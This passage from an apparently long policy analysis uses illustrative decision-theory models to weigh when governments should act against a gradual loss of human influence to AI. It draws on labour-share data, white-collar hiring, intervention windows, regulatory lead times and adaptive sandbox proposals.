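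The finding about industries doesn't rule out AI, because a firm that replaces staff with software lowers the labour share of its own industry. A late recovery in the labour share would support the cyclical explanation. But the share also recovered little after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, when AI was not a plausible cause, so the lack of a recovery would be only weak evidence that AI is responsible.

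Others give technology a larger role. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) finds that technological change explains some of the recent fall, and finds less evidence for a separate increase in market power. The economist Brent Neiman thinks new technology, with AI as the latest example, is probably the most important cause. In Neiman's international research, the labour share generally fell most where computing and communications equipment had become cheapest, and it fell even in countries with strong unions. That is good evidence about technology in general, but the trend predates today's AI systems.

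It is also unclear who gained what employees lost. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, a post for the think tank ITIF, compares how different kinds of income grew between early 2015 and early 2026. Wages and salaries rose by 68%, while dividends and interest paid to individuals rose only 52%. Rental income, which includes the benefit homeowners get from living in their own homes, rose by 92%, and taxes on production and imports by 87%. The profits companies kept rose by 168%.

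Long regards retained profits as reassuring because companies can invest them, but they are less reassuring as a sign of human influence. If the concern is who directs the economy's resources, money that companies keep and spend on automation matters more than money they pay to shareholders, because the latter at least goes to people. The figures do not show how much of the retained profits went to AI.

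### The missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The groups estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept to its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

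This resembles the benefits agency, which stops training new caseworkers before it replaces its current ones. A government that tracked only layoffs and unemployment would miss it.

The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on extending an old trend for about seven years. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than before even without AI, nearly half the gap would disappear.

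Comparing industries is more informative. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but close to its average in the economy as a whole. Interest rates affect every industry, so they cannot easily explain the difference unless the industries that use AI widely are also the most sensitive to rates. But the average includes the hiring boom, and if those industries hired unusually many beginners then, a return to normal would look like an effect of AI.

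Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) draws a milder conclusion from surveys of firms in and around New York. The two accounts are compatible if firms keep their existing staff but hire fewer people. Even if AI caused the entire gap, fewer office jobs would not by themselves mean that people had lost control of their institutions.

### How much one sign should change the decision

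Suppose, for illustration, that a record low in the pay share had a 90% chance of appearing by now if the harm is real and, because the share was already falling, a 60% chance even if it is not. The record low is then 1.5 times as likely if the harm is real. This is the same ratio as for a decade without public disputes, so it also raises the probability that the harm is real from 0.2 to 0.27.

That is above the limit of 0.25, so this one weak sign changes the decision. To change it, a sign only needs to be a third more likely with real harm than without it. But if the chance of a record low without the harm were 70% instead of 60%, the probability of harm would rise only to 0.24, and the government should keep waiting. No available data could show which figure is right.

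This close to the limit, a mistake in either direction costs the government less than 1.5 units on average. Acting today costs 15 units, while waiting costs about 16.4 at a probability of 0.27 and about 14.6 at 0.24.

Two signs can justify a larger change than one only if they are independent. If the missing jobs were also 1.5 times as likely with real harm as without it, and were independent of the pay share, the probability would rise to 0.36. But slow hiring reduces the total that employers pay, so the two statistics partly record the same event. If the missing jobs add no new information, the probability stays at 0.27.

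A government that has already waited needs much stronger evidence to justify intervening. In the example, a late intervention is worthwhile without further learning only if the probability of real harm exceeds about 0.43. To get there from 0.2, the government would have to see a sign that is at least three times as likely if the harm is real as if it is not. A sign that would justify intervening today might therefore be too weak to justify the same measure in five years.

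### How long a trend takes to emerge

A trend could be stronger evidence than a single measurement, but it takes time to appear. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, warns that armed forces might not detect small losses of human control until they have already ceded authority. It suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might reveal the loss sooner, once researchers define it more clearly.

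Suppose, again for illustration, that AI lowers the pay share by 0.3 percentage points a year, and that other influences move each annual reading by about 1 point in either direction. Statisticians often treat a trend as established when it is at least two standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the trend that chance alone would produce. With *n* annual readings and a noise of 1 point, it is:

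standard error = 1 ÷ √(*n*(*n*² − 1) ÷ 12)

With eight annual readings, the standard error is 0.154, so a drift of 0.3 is 1.94 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual detection threshold of 1.96. A ninth reading raises this to 2.32. Detecting the drift therefore takes about eight years, or about five if it is twice as large. Random variation could still hide a drift of 0.3 after eight years, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take about ten.

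In real economic data, a recession or boom affects several years in a row, so each new reading adds less information than the formula assumes. If half of each year's deviation carries over into the next, and the deviations are still typically 1 point, detection takes about ten years instead of eight.

Statisticians also revise their figures. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, reported a labour share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026 from preliminary data. By August the figure was 53.7%. That revision of 0.4 percentage points is larger than a year of the assumed drift.

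Detecting a decline is also easier than attributing it to AI. Based on figures in Fortune, employee pay fell by about 0.15 points a year between 1980 and 2025. If half of the 0.3-point drift is a continuation of this older decline, the part due to AI would take about 12 years to detect, even if the older trend were known exactly.

Climate economists faced the same difficulty. *Bayesian Learning, Growth, and Pollution* (Kelly and Kolstad, 1999) models a government that learns from temperature records how strongly greenhouse gases warm the planet. Learning took on the order of a century in the model because temperatures vary so much from year to year. Cutting emissions slowed it further, because less warming is harder to detect. Climate researchers could also draw on physics, but nobody has a comparably reliable theory of how societies lose control of their institutions.

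More evidence can make beliefs less accurate. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster (2008) call this "negative learning" in a paper of that name. In one of their cases, improved models led scientists in the early 1980s to lower their estimates of future ozone loss, shortly before the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole.

A recovery in the pay share could mislead a government in the same way. Suppose the government believes that a recovery is three times as likely if AI is harmless as if it is harmful. Seeing one would lower its estimate of the probability of harm from 0.2 to about 0.08. But if recoveries are equally likely either way, because they follow the business cycle, the estimate should have stayed at 0.2. Further recoveries would increase the government's false confidence.

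### Waiting for imperfect signs

Both missed harms and false alarms make waiting more expensive. Suppose the government waits five years and then intervenes only if a warning sign appears. As before, a real harm costs it 60 if the sign appears and 100 if it does not. If the sign is a false alarm, it pays 30 for a late intervention that it did not need. The average cost of waiting is:

0.2 × (60 × sensitivity + 100 × (1 − sensitivity)) + 0.8 × 30 × false alarm rate

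This simplifies to 20 − 8 × sensitivity + 24 × false alarm rate. The table gives the cost for four signs, along with the probability of harm above which the government should act today instead of waiting. The numbers are illustrative.

| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Cost of waiting | Act today if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 14.0 | 0.22 |
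| 0.8 | 0.2 | 18.4 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 18.4 | 0.16 |

Acting today costs 15, so only the first two signs are good enough to wait for. For waiting to be better, a sign's sensitivity must be above 0.775 if its false alarm rate is 0.05, and above 0.925 if the rate is 0.1. If the false alarm rate is higher than 0.125, waiting is worse even if the sign never misses a real harm.

False alarms matter this much because the harm is improbable. Cases without harm outnumber cases with it four to one, so a small false-alarm rate produces many needless interventions.

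Neither of the current readings would probably meet these requirements. Both have several plausible causes other than AI, so false alarms are likely, and either could look normal while people lost influence over the state. The planted errors in the benefits agency are more promising, because accurate software would not cause caseworkers to miss them unless the caseworkers had also stopped paying attention.

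### How much proof to require

People who agree on the data can still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before acting. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They argue that AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and they set out 15 regulatory goals for doing so.

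Slow, diffuse harms are especially easy to neglect. If a government applies the same standard of proof to a loss of influence as to a cyberattack, it will tend to act on the cyberattack and ignore the loss of influence, regardless of which is more dangerous.

Long, writing about inequality rather than AI risk, warns against "single-variable thinking", in which politicians and commentators see one falling number and conclude that the whole economy is failing workers. The same objection applies to anyone who cites the 49.6% figure as proof of disempowerment. With dozens of possible indicators, some will reach record levels in any year by chance, and a government that responds to each one will often intervene needlessly. For a similar reason, Rinehart prefers to wait and see where problems arise.

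To compare standards for intervening in the structural risk example, suppose that the government takes six annual readings of the pay share over five years, and that the share drifts down by 0.3 points a year only if the harm is real. The government intervenes if the estimated downward trend exceeds a chosen number of standard errors.

| Standard of proof | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Cost of waiting |
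|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 0.60 | 0.16 | 19.0 |
| 1.5 standard errors | 0.40 | 0.07 | 18.4 |
| 2 standard errors | 0.23 | 0.02 | 18.7 |
| 3 standard errors | 0.04 | 0.001 | 19.7 |

The best standard of evidence is about 1.5 standard errors, which supports Casper and colleagues because it is below the scientific convention of 2. The result also supports Long, since lowering the standard to 1 is worse than keeping it at 2. The choice makes little difference here because acting today costs only 15. Five years of data on the pay share are too little to make waiting worthwhile under any standard.

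The right standard of evidence also depends on what the measure costs, so a reporting duty should require less evidence than a ban on automated decisions. If an intervention cost 5 instead of 15 today, with the same locked-in share and cost multiplier, the government should act at any probability of harm above 0.125. It already puts the probability at 0.2, so it would need no further evidence. If the intervention cost 25, the government should wait until the probability exceeded 0.31, which would take a sign about 1.8 times as likely to appear if the harm is real as if it is not.

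Better evidence is also valuable, but there is a limit to how much a government should pay for it. In the example, raising a sign's sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowering its false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the cost of waiting from 18.4 to 14. But with the weaker sign, the government would have acted today at a cost of 15, so the better sign saves it only 1 unit. If developing that sign costs more than 1, the government should intervene now.

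## Intervention costs that rise with delay

A government that waits for better evidence may have to pay more to act on it. The structural risk example represents this increase with the cost multiplier *g*, which has been 2 so far. The cost of a measure could rise by much more than that, or fall, and whether waiting is worthwhile can depend on how much it changes.

### Why the same measure costs more later

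Suppose the intervention is a rule that an official must decide every refused claim at the benefits agency. If the government adopts the rule today, the caseworkers are still there, so it mainly has to pay them and accept slower decisions. After five years of automation, few experienced caseworkers would be left to train new ones. Say the agency needs 1,000 caseworkers, and each trained one can teach four newcomers a year, who can then teach others. The agency could rebuild its workforce in one year if it had 200 caseworkers left, but would need three years if it had only eight.

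Software suppliers and other companies will also have built their products and contracts around automated decisions. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva, 2018) analyses a similar problem with coal-fired power stations, which have little use except producing power. In its economic model, society should stop investing in polluting equipment earlier if nobody can convert it to another use, because a later climate policy would leave some of it idle. The effect appears only if the climate target is strict, so a mild rule on AI might waste little investment. But the model assumes investors foresee the policy correctly. Companies that don't expect strict AI rules will keep building, and a late rule would then make more of their investment worthless.

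Those companies would have good reason to fight the rule, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to give them the means. Lobbying that fails to stop a measure can still raise the cost of each case it covers. If companies win exemptions for a quarter of all cases and the government still spends as much as before, the cost per covered case rises by a third.

The government also gives up more by restricting AI once the technology has improved. A country loses little by limiting AI that is only slightly better than the staff it replaces, but it loses more output and security from the same limit once rivals have reorganised their industries and armed forces around much better systems. This matters less for a benefits agency, which has no foreign competitor.

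The table shows one way in which these effects could double the price from 15 to 30. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the cost | Today | After waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' pay and slower decisions | 12 | 12 |
| Recruiting and training staff, reopening offices | 0 | 6 |
| Replacing systems and contracts built around AI | 1 | 5 |
| Overcoming resistance | 1 | 3 |
| Falling behind rivals | 1 | 4 |
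| Total | 15 | 30 |

If each of the four increases were twice as large, the total would be 45 and *g* would be 3. Measurements that could show which figure is more realistic are hard to find. Baldwin and colleagues' results come from a simulated economy, and the costs of retiring a power station may be a poor guide to the costs of rebuilding an office.

Anyone estimating *g* also has to keep it separate from the locked-in share *s*, which covers only losses that money cannot repair. Counting the missing caseworkers under both would make waiting look worse than it is.

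### How large an increase justifies acting today

The average cost of waiting in the example is 0.2 × (100*s* + 15*g*), or 20*s* + 3*g*. Acting today costs 15, so the two policies cost the same when:

*s* = 0.75 − 0.15*g*

With *s* at 0.3, the break-even multiplier is 3, so the government should act today if waiting would more than triple the price. Each further price increase of 15, the original price, affects the decision as much as locking in another 15% of the harm.

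| Cost multiplier (*g*) | Cost of waiting if *s* is 0.3 | Act today if *s* exceeds | Act today if *s* is 0.3 and the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

If the price rises above about 4.7 times its original level, the late intervention costs more than the 70 units of harm it would prevent. The government would then have no reason to buy it, and waiting would cost 20 units, the same as never acting.

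*Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy* (Bretteville and Aaheim, 2003) compares two mistakes, cutting emissions too little at first and cutting them too much. It adds the expected cost of correcting each mistake to the corresponding option value. Early action is better if the total for cutting too little is larger. In the structural risk example, a government that wrongly waits suffers 30 units of permanent harm and pays 15 more for the intervention. This happens in one case out of five, so the average loss is 9. A government that acts needlessly wastes 15 in the other four cases, an average loss of 12. Waiting is therefore better by 3. If delay triples the price, the extra payment rises from 15 to 30 and the average loss from either mistake is 12, which is the break-even point.

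Bretteville and Aaheim also report Fisher's argument that climate models tend to favour waiting because their assumptions make deferring emissions cuts cheap. The structural risk example would be similarly biased if it left out the rise in price. With *g* at 1, waiting would appear to cost 9 instead of 12.

The length of the delay matters too. A price that doubles in five years rises by about 15% a year and triples in just under eight years. It would also take about eight years to detect the drift assumed earlier from the pay share. If the government had to wait that long for evidence, acting today would be slightly better, even if no more of the harm became permanent in the extra three years.

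### A race between evidence and a closing window

Delay makes some interventions impossible, rather than just steadily harder. The intervention window is the time during which a government can still adopt a measure and the measure can still work. It might close because the companies affected have become too powerful to regulate, or because no one remains who could run the agency responsible without AI.

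Suppose that, if the harm is real, evidence of it arrives at a constant rate of λ a year, while the window closes at a constant rate of *h* a year. In any short period, the chances of the two events are in the ratio λ to *h*. The probability that the evidence arrives first is therefore:

λ ÷ (λ + *h*)

Let *x* be the chance that a delayed response to a real harm comes in time. If it comes too late, society suffers the full harm, just as it would if the harm were never discovered. By the same calculation as before, waiting costs 20 − 8*x* on average, so it is better than acting today only if *x* is above 0.625. If the government responds as soon as the evidence arrives, *x* is the chance that the evidence arrives before the window closes. Waiting is then better only if evidence arrives at more than 1.67 times the rate at which the window closes. If the window stays open for 20 years on average,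 the evidence must take less than 12 years on average.

This result assumes that there are no false alarms, that the government is willing to wait for as long as the window is open, and that the window closes all at once. It also assumes that the locked-in share and the price are the same whether the evidence arrives in year one or year fifteen, which makes waiting look better than it is if the evidence comes late. If the price tripled instead of doubling, a timely response would cost 15 on average, and waiting could at best match acting today.

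The constant rate *h* also means that the window might close next year. If the government knew that the window would stay open for exactly 20 years, it could justify waiting for evidence that took up to about 20 years on average to arrive, instead of 12. A known deadline, such as the date when the last trained caseworkers retire, makes waiting safer than an unknown one with the same average, but few of the ways a government might lose control have a known date.

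The model treats the arrival of evidence and the closing of the window as independent, but deployment may drive both. If automation spreads twice as fast, it might both produce evidence and close the window twice as quickly. The chance that the evidence comes first would then stay the same, because the ratio of the rates would not change. Faster deployment would then be harmful in this model only if the government could not respond any faster than before.

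### The time it takes to make a rule

Governments need time to turn evidence into a rule that is in force. If this takes *L* years, the window must stay open for *L* years after the evidence arrives, so the chance of responding in time falls to:

*x* = λ ÷ (λ + *h*) × e^(−*hL*)

In the table, evidence takes ten years on average to arrive, and the window stays open for 20 years on average. The last column gives the shortest average window for which waiting would still be the better policy if the evidence arrived at once, the assumption most favourable to waiting.

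| Time from evidence to a rule in force | Chance of responding in time | Cost of waiting | Shortest average window if evidence is immediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 14.7 | No minimum |
| 18 months | 0.62 | 15.1 | 3.2 years |
| 5 years | 0.52 | 15.8 | 10.6 years |
| 13 years | 0.35 | 17.2 | 27.7 years |

With these illustrative rates, waiting is only slightly better than acting today even if the government responds instantly, and it is worse if the lead time is more than about 15 months. Doubling both rates leaves the first row unchanged but reduces the chance of responding in time from 0.62 to 0.57 when the lead time is 18 months.

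The longest and shortest lead times in the table have real counterparts. The 18 months come from the SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that most of the bill's measures would take that long to start, which they consider its biggest problem. The bill's sponsors wrote it much faster. They announced an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. The 18 months would begin only once the bill became law, so the full lead time would be longer.

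Some powers would be available sooner. The draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The White House has also shown that it can move quickly. In early December, Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. But an order to halt a dangerous model would not restore the caseworkers an agency had lost. The draft's power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow might do more to reduce structural risk, because it could leave more time to intervene.

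The 13 years come from UN talks on autonomous weapons, which could make a state less dependent on human soldiers. In November 2026, the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

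The 13 years of talks reflect political opposition, not just the time it takes to write a rule. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but major arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Any one country could block an agreement under the consensus procedure, and earlier evidence might not have changed that. The window also did not fully close during the talks. Activists told ABC News that drones that can choose and strike targets independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widely used. This is consistent with the rates in the table, since a window that closes at a rate of 5% a year has about an even chance of staying open for 13 years.

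AI capabilities have changed much faster than either process. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. In March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). By July the best verified score was 7.78% (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). On the standard setup, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*), and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70% in November (ARC Prize results, discussed in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

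Some of that rise may reflect the settings used to run the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such an effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But tripling July's score of 7.78% would have raised it only to about 23%, so most of the later increase probably has other causes.

The rise took eight months, less than half the length of the SAFE AI Act's delay. A rule that relied on what AI could not do in March might have been out of date before it took effect. The intervention window doesn't necessarily close at the same speed. A benefits agency becomes hard to reform only after it has bought a system, changed its procedures and lost its staff, and higher test scores don't automatically lead to any of these. For structural risk, the relevant comparison is between the time needed to make a rule and the time institutions take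 to reorganise around AI, neither of which benchmarks measure.

### When waiting makes intervention cheaper

Delay can also lower the cost of an intervention. Researchers may develop better ways to monitor automated decisions, regulators may gain expertise, and voters may become more willing to accept the cost. Baldwin and colleagues describe a similar case for tightening climate policy gradually, partly because it leaves time to develop cheaper clean technology and puts less pressure on owners to retire equipment early.

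If the price halved during the delay, so that *g* was 0.5, waiting would cost 0.2 × (30 + 7.5) = 7.5, half as much as acting today. The government should then act today only if the probability of harm was above 0.4, or if waiting would lock in more than 67.5% of the harm. The chance of responding in time would only have to exceed 0.4, so waiting could be the better policy even if evidence arrived somewhat more slowly than the window closed.

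A large enough fall in price would justify waiting even if the government learned nothing about the harm. It could intervene in five years regardless, paying 7.5 and accepting an average of 6 in locked-in harm, for a total of 13.5 instead of the 15 it would pay today. In Traeger's terms, the simple option value rises from zero to 6.5. Someone who recommends waiting on these grounds needs to explain why the price will fall, but doesn't have to show that the evidence will improve. Even if the late intervention were free, though, the government should act today if delay would lock in more than 75% of the harm.

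The best time to act depends as much on why the price falls as on how far it falls. Baldwin and colleagues contrast the case for gradual policy with the view that clean technology becomes cheaper mainly through use, as producers gain experience. On that view, delaying its use also delays the savings. In their model, early investment in renewable energy is crucial both to bring down its cost and to avoid leaving fossil-fuel equipment idle later. They acknowledge that other researchers find that learning through use has an ambiguous effect on the best time to cut emissions.

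AI regulation probably involves both kinds of saving. Software for detecting errors may improve even if a government adopts no rules, because companies want it for their own use. But inspectors learn to inspect automated agencies by inspecting them. If a government waits for their expertise to grow without giving them anything to inspect, inspections may cost just as much later.

Intervening has recently become politically easier in the United States. In June 2026, a bipartisan House draft bill would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. They also mention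 a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. Supporters of strict rules who waited from June to December would therefore have found it easier to propose them, although none of the three proposals has become law.

Greater support doesn't guarantee a better law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a weak federal bill could close the policy window by forestalling stronger rules. The bill was a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, which leaked in October. Stronger proposals appeared within two months, so the draft alone did not close the window, though enacting it might have. If Hashim is right, a government can miss the window by passing a weak law as well as by passing none.

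Public support would lower only some of the costs in the earlier breakdown. Suppose it removed the 3 units for overcoming resistance, and better tools halved the 12 units for officials' pay and slower decisions. The late intervention would then cost 21 units instead of 30, so *g* would be 1.4 and waiting would cost 10.2 instead of 12. But the tools may be worth less than they appear. Software that summarises each claim could halve the time an official needs to decide it, but an official who reads only the summary may not exercise much judgment.

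## Preparing to act without committing

Besides acting today or waiting, a government can prepare by taking cheap early steps that make a later intervention faster, cheaper or better informed without committing the government to it. For example, the benefits agency could keep some trained caseworkers and write its software contracts so that it can end automated decisions without paying a penalty.

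Suppose that preparation costs 2 in the structural risk example and keeps the locked-in share at 0.1 and the cost multiplier at 1. If the harm proves real, society suffers 10 units of it and the government pays 15 to prevent the rest. The average cost is:

2 + 0.2 × (10 + 15) = 7

In this illustrative example, waiting without preparation costs 12 units and acting today costs 15. Preparation reduces the later costs from 12 to 5, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 7. Of the 7 units saved, 4 come from the smaller locked-in share and 3 from the lower price.

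A multiplier of 1 is optimistic. In the earlier breakdown of how the price could rise from 15 to 30, a reserve of caseworkers and better contracts would avoid 10 of the extra 15 units. The other 5 come from resistance from companies and competition from rivals, which these preparations would not reduce, so the late intervention would cost 20. The reserve might also cost more than 2. Keeping 200 of the agency's 1,000 caseworkers, enough to rebuild the workforce in a year, would cost about a fifth of the 12 units for pay and slower decisions, or 2.4. Preparation would then cost 8.4 in total, still well below 12.

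Preparation also makes the decision less sensitive to the probability of harm. Under the original assumptions, preparing is the best of the three policies when that probability is between about 0.06 and 0.52. A government that puts the probability at 0.2 and one that puts it at 0.3 would disagree about whether to wait or act today, but both should prepare.

These figures are for a government that will learn for certain whether the harm is real. If the warning sign is imperfect, a real harm costs a prepared government 25 when the sign appears and 100 when it does not, and a false alarm costs 15. Including the 2 for preparation, the average cost is 22 − 15 × sensitivity + 12 × false alarm rate.

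| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Cost of waiting unprepared | Cost of preparing and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 18.4 | 12.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 18.4 | 15.7 |

The third sign was too weak to be worth waiting for without preparation, because acting today costs 15. Preparing makes it worth waiting for, but the fourth sign is still too weak.

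### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now while they build up their ability to regulate it well. The argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that "transformative" AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years.
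2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to govern them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

An earlier version of the essay listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Without that assumption, pessimists can also accept the argument, but Winter and Bullock still rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

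Most of their measures give the government information or expertise. Frontier developers would publish their safety policies and report sensitive details confidentially to a regulator, and auditors would later check that the companies followed their own plans. The law would protect employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. Governments would also test models, set security standards against theft and hire more experts, perhaps including a "reserve corps" from the private sector for emergencies. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided on a federal approach.

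Winter and Bullock also want regulators, not legislators, to define which models a rule covers, because a regulator can update a definition faster. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

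Winter and Bullock claim that all this would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. That is convincing for reporting. A proposed federal rule, since abandoned, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months, and the companies did not object to the basic idea. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that audits are more burdensome.

They are less convincing when they say that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital on preparation. In the structural risk example, preparation is never worth more than the 7 units it saves. Larger stakes would raise that limit but not remove it, and a measure that didn't reduce the locked-in share, make it easier to act later or improve the evidence would be worth nothing, however large the stakes.

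The proposal has opponents on both sides. Libertarians such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which the government mostly enforces existing laws. Bullock (2026), a shorter article, acknowledges that they may fear a government able to regulate will invent reasons to do so. Bullock can't rule out abuse, but argues that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies will be better off with a competent regulator than an unprepared one. Other opponents want strict rules now and think the proposal does too little. Bullock replies that they should still prefer it to the status quo, which is true as long as preparing doesn't delay the stricter rules.

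For structural risk, the main weakness of these measures is that they provide information about the companies that build AI, while the benefits agency only buys it. A regulator could know in detail how well a model can help with weapons without knowing how many caseworkers the agency has left. The fourth assumption applies to the agency more directly than the other assumptions do, because rebuilding a lost workforce would take years.

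### What has to start early

Some preparation can wait. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, considers which work is most valuable early and which is better left until later. One reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that people see distant problems poorly and may waste detailed work on the wrong one. Course setting (choosing a direction), self-improvement (gaining skills and knowledge) and growth (attracting more people and resources) are worth doing early because they improve the work that follows. Ord therefore recommends more effort on these three over the following decade.

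The last consideration is serial depth, the number of steps that must follow one another. Extra money does little to speed up work with many such steps. If the benefits agency had only eight caseworkers left, it would need three years to rebuild its workforce, however much the government spent. The agency should therefore keep its trainers now, but it can wait to decide exactly which appeals a person must hear until it knows what the software does badly.

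In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody can know when AI will transform society, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. This uncertainty is another reason to start with work that takes a long time, because a government that needs its caseworkers sooner than expected cannot hurry their training.

A pilot is another way to build capacity early. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a pilot makes a firm better at using AI, and it is better than waiting exactly when this added capability is worth more than the pilot costs. The earlier discussion treated limited trials as a source of evidence about harm instead.

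Suppose a firm can deploy AI next year at a cost of 10, and the technology is equally likely to be worth 8 or 14 to it. If the firm waits, it will deploy only if the value turns out to be 14, for an average gain of 2. A pilot that makes the firm 25% better at using AI raises the two values to 10 and 17.5, and the average gain to 3.75, so the firm should pay up to 1.75 for the pilot. If the technology were instead worth 5 or 17, which is the same on average but more uncertain, the pilot would be worth about 2.1.

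A government could pilot its intervention. If officials in one region made the final decision on every claim the software refused, the agency would learn how many staff it needs and how they can review a case without simply approving the software's answer. This would make a national rule cheaper and more likely to work.

### The adaptive sandbox

While a government prepares, it still has to decide how far deployment may go. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024, revised November 2025) propose an "adaptive sandbox", in which a developer may proceed freely up to a hard limit that the regulator moves as its own evidence changes.

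In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a firm decides how far to develop or deploy it but can't reverse what it has done. The firm and the regulator learn as the technology advances, but the firm learns at least as much as the regulator, which can't see what the firm has learned. The firm also accepts more risk than the regulator would, perhaps because other people would bear part of the harm.

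The sandbox works as follows:

1. The regulator works out how far it would take the technology if it were in control and had only its own evidence. That point is the limit, and it changes as the evidence does.
2. Below the limit, the regulator neither taxes nor subsidises progress. If the firm stops early, it has probably learned something discouraging. A more cautious regulator with the same information would also want to stop, so the firm's private knowledge can only help.
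3. At the limit, the firm must stop, however confident it is. It can continue only if the regulator's own evidence improves enough to raise the limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better result for a regulator that doesn't know what the firm will learn. They also show that the regulator would have no reason to abandon the policy halfway through.

The third step is justified even though the firm might have good reasons for its confidence, because the regulator can't tell whether the firm is confident enough to satisfy society or only itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the second case "weak optimism" and show that it is the worst kind of learning for a regulator without a hard limit.

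Suppose a technology has three stages. The firm and the regulator both start 80% confident that it is safe, and both accept the first stage. The firm will enter the second stage if its confidence reaches 84% and the third if it reaches 88%. The regulator would require 93% and 96%. If the technology is harmful, bad news has a 24% chance of appearing in the first stage and a 28% chance in the second.

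If the first stage is quiet, the firm uses Bayes's rule to raise its confidence to 84%, which is just enough to continue. A quiet second stage raises it to 88%, again just enough. The firm has reasoned correctly, but a harmful technology has a 55% chance of reaching the third stage, whereas the regulator would have stopped after the first. If nobody could have learned anything, the firm would have stayed at 80% and also stopped after the first stage, so a little learning made the outcome worse.

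A tax doesn't reliably solve this problem. The regulator can set a tax that makes the firm behave well given what people believe today, but that tax will become too weak as quiet periods make the firm more confident. Subsidies are worse than leaving progress untaxed because they encourage the firm to continue even after bad news.

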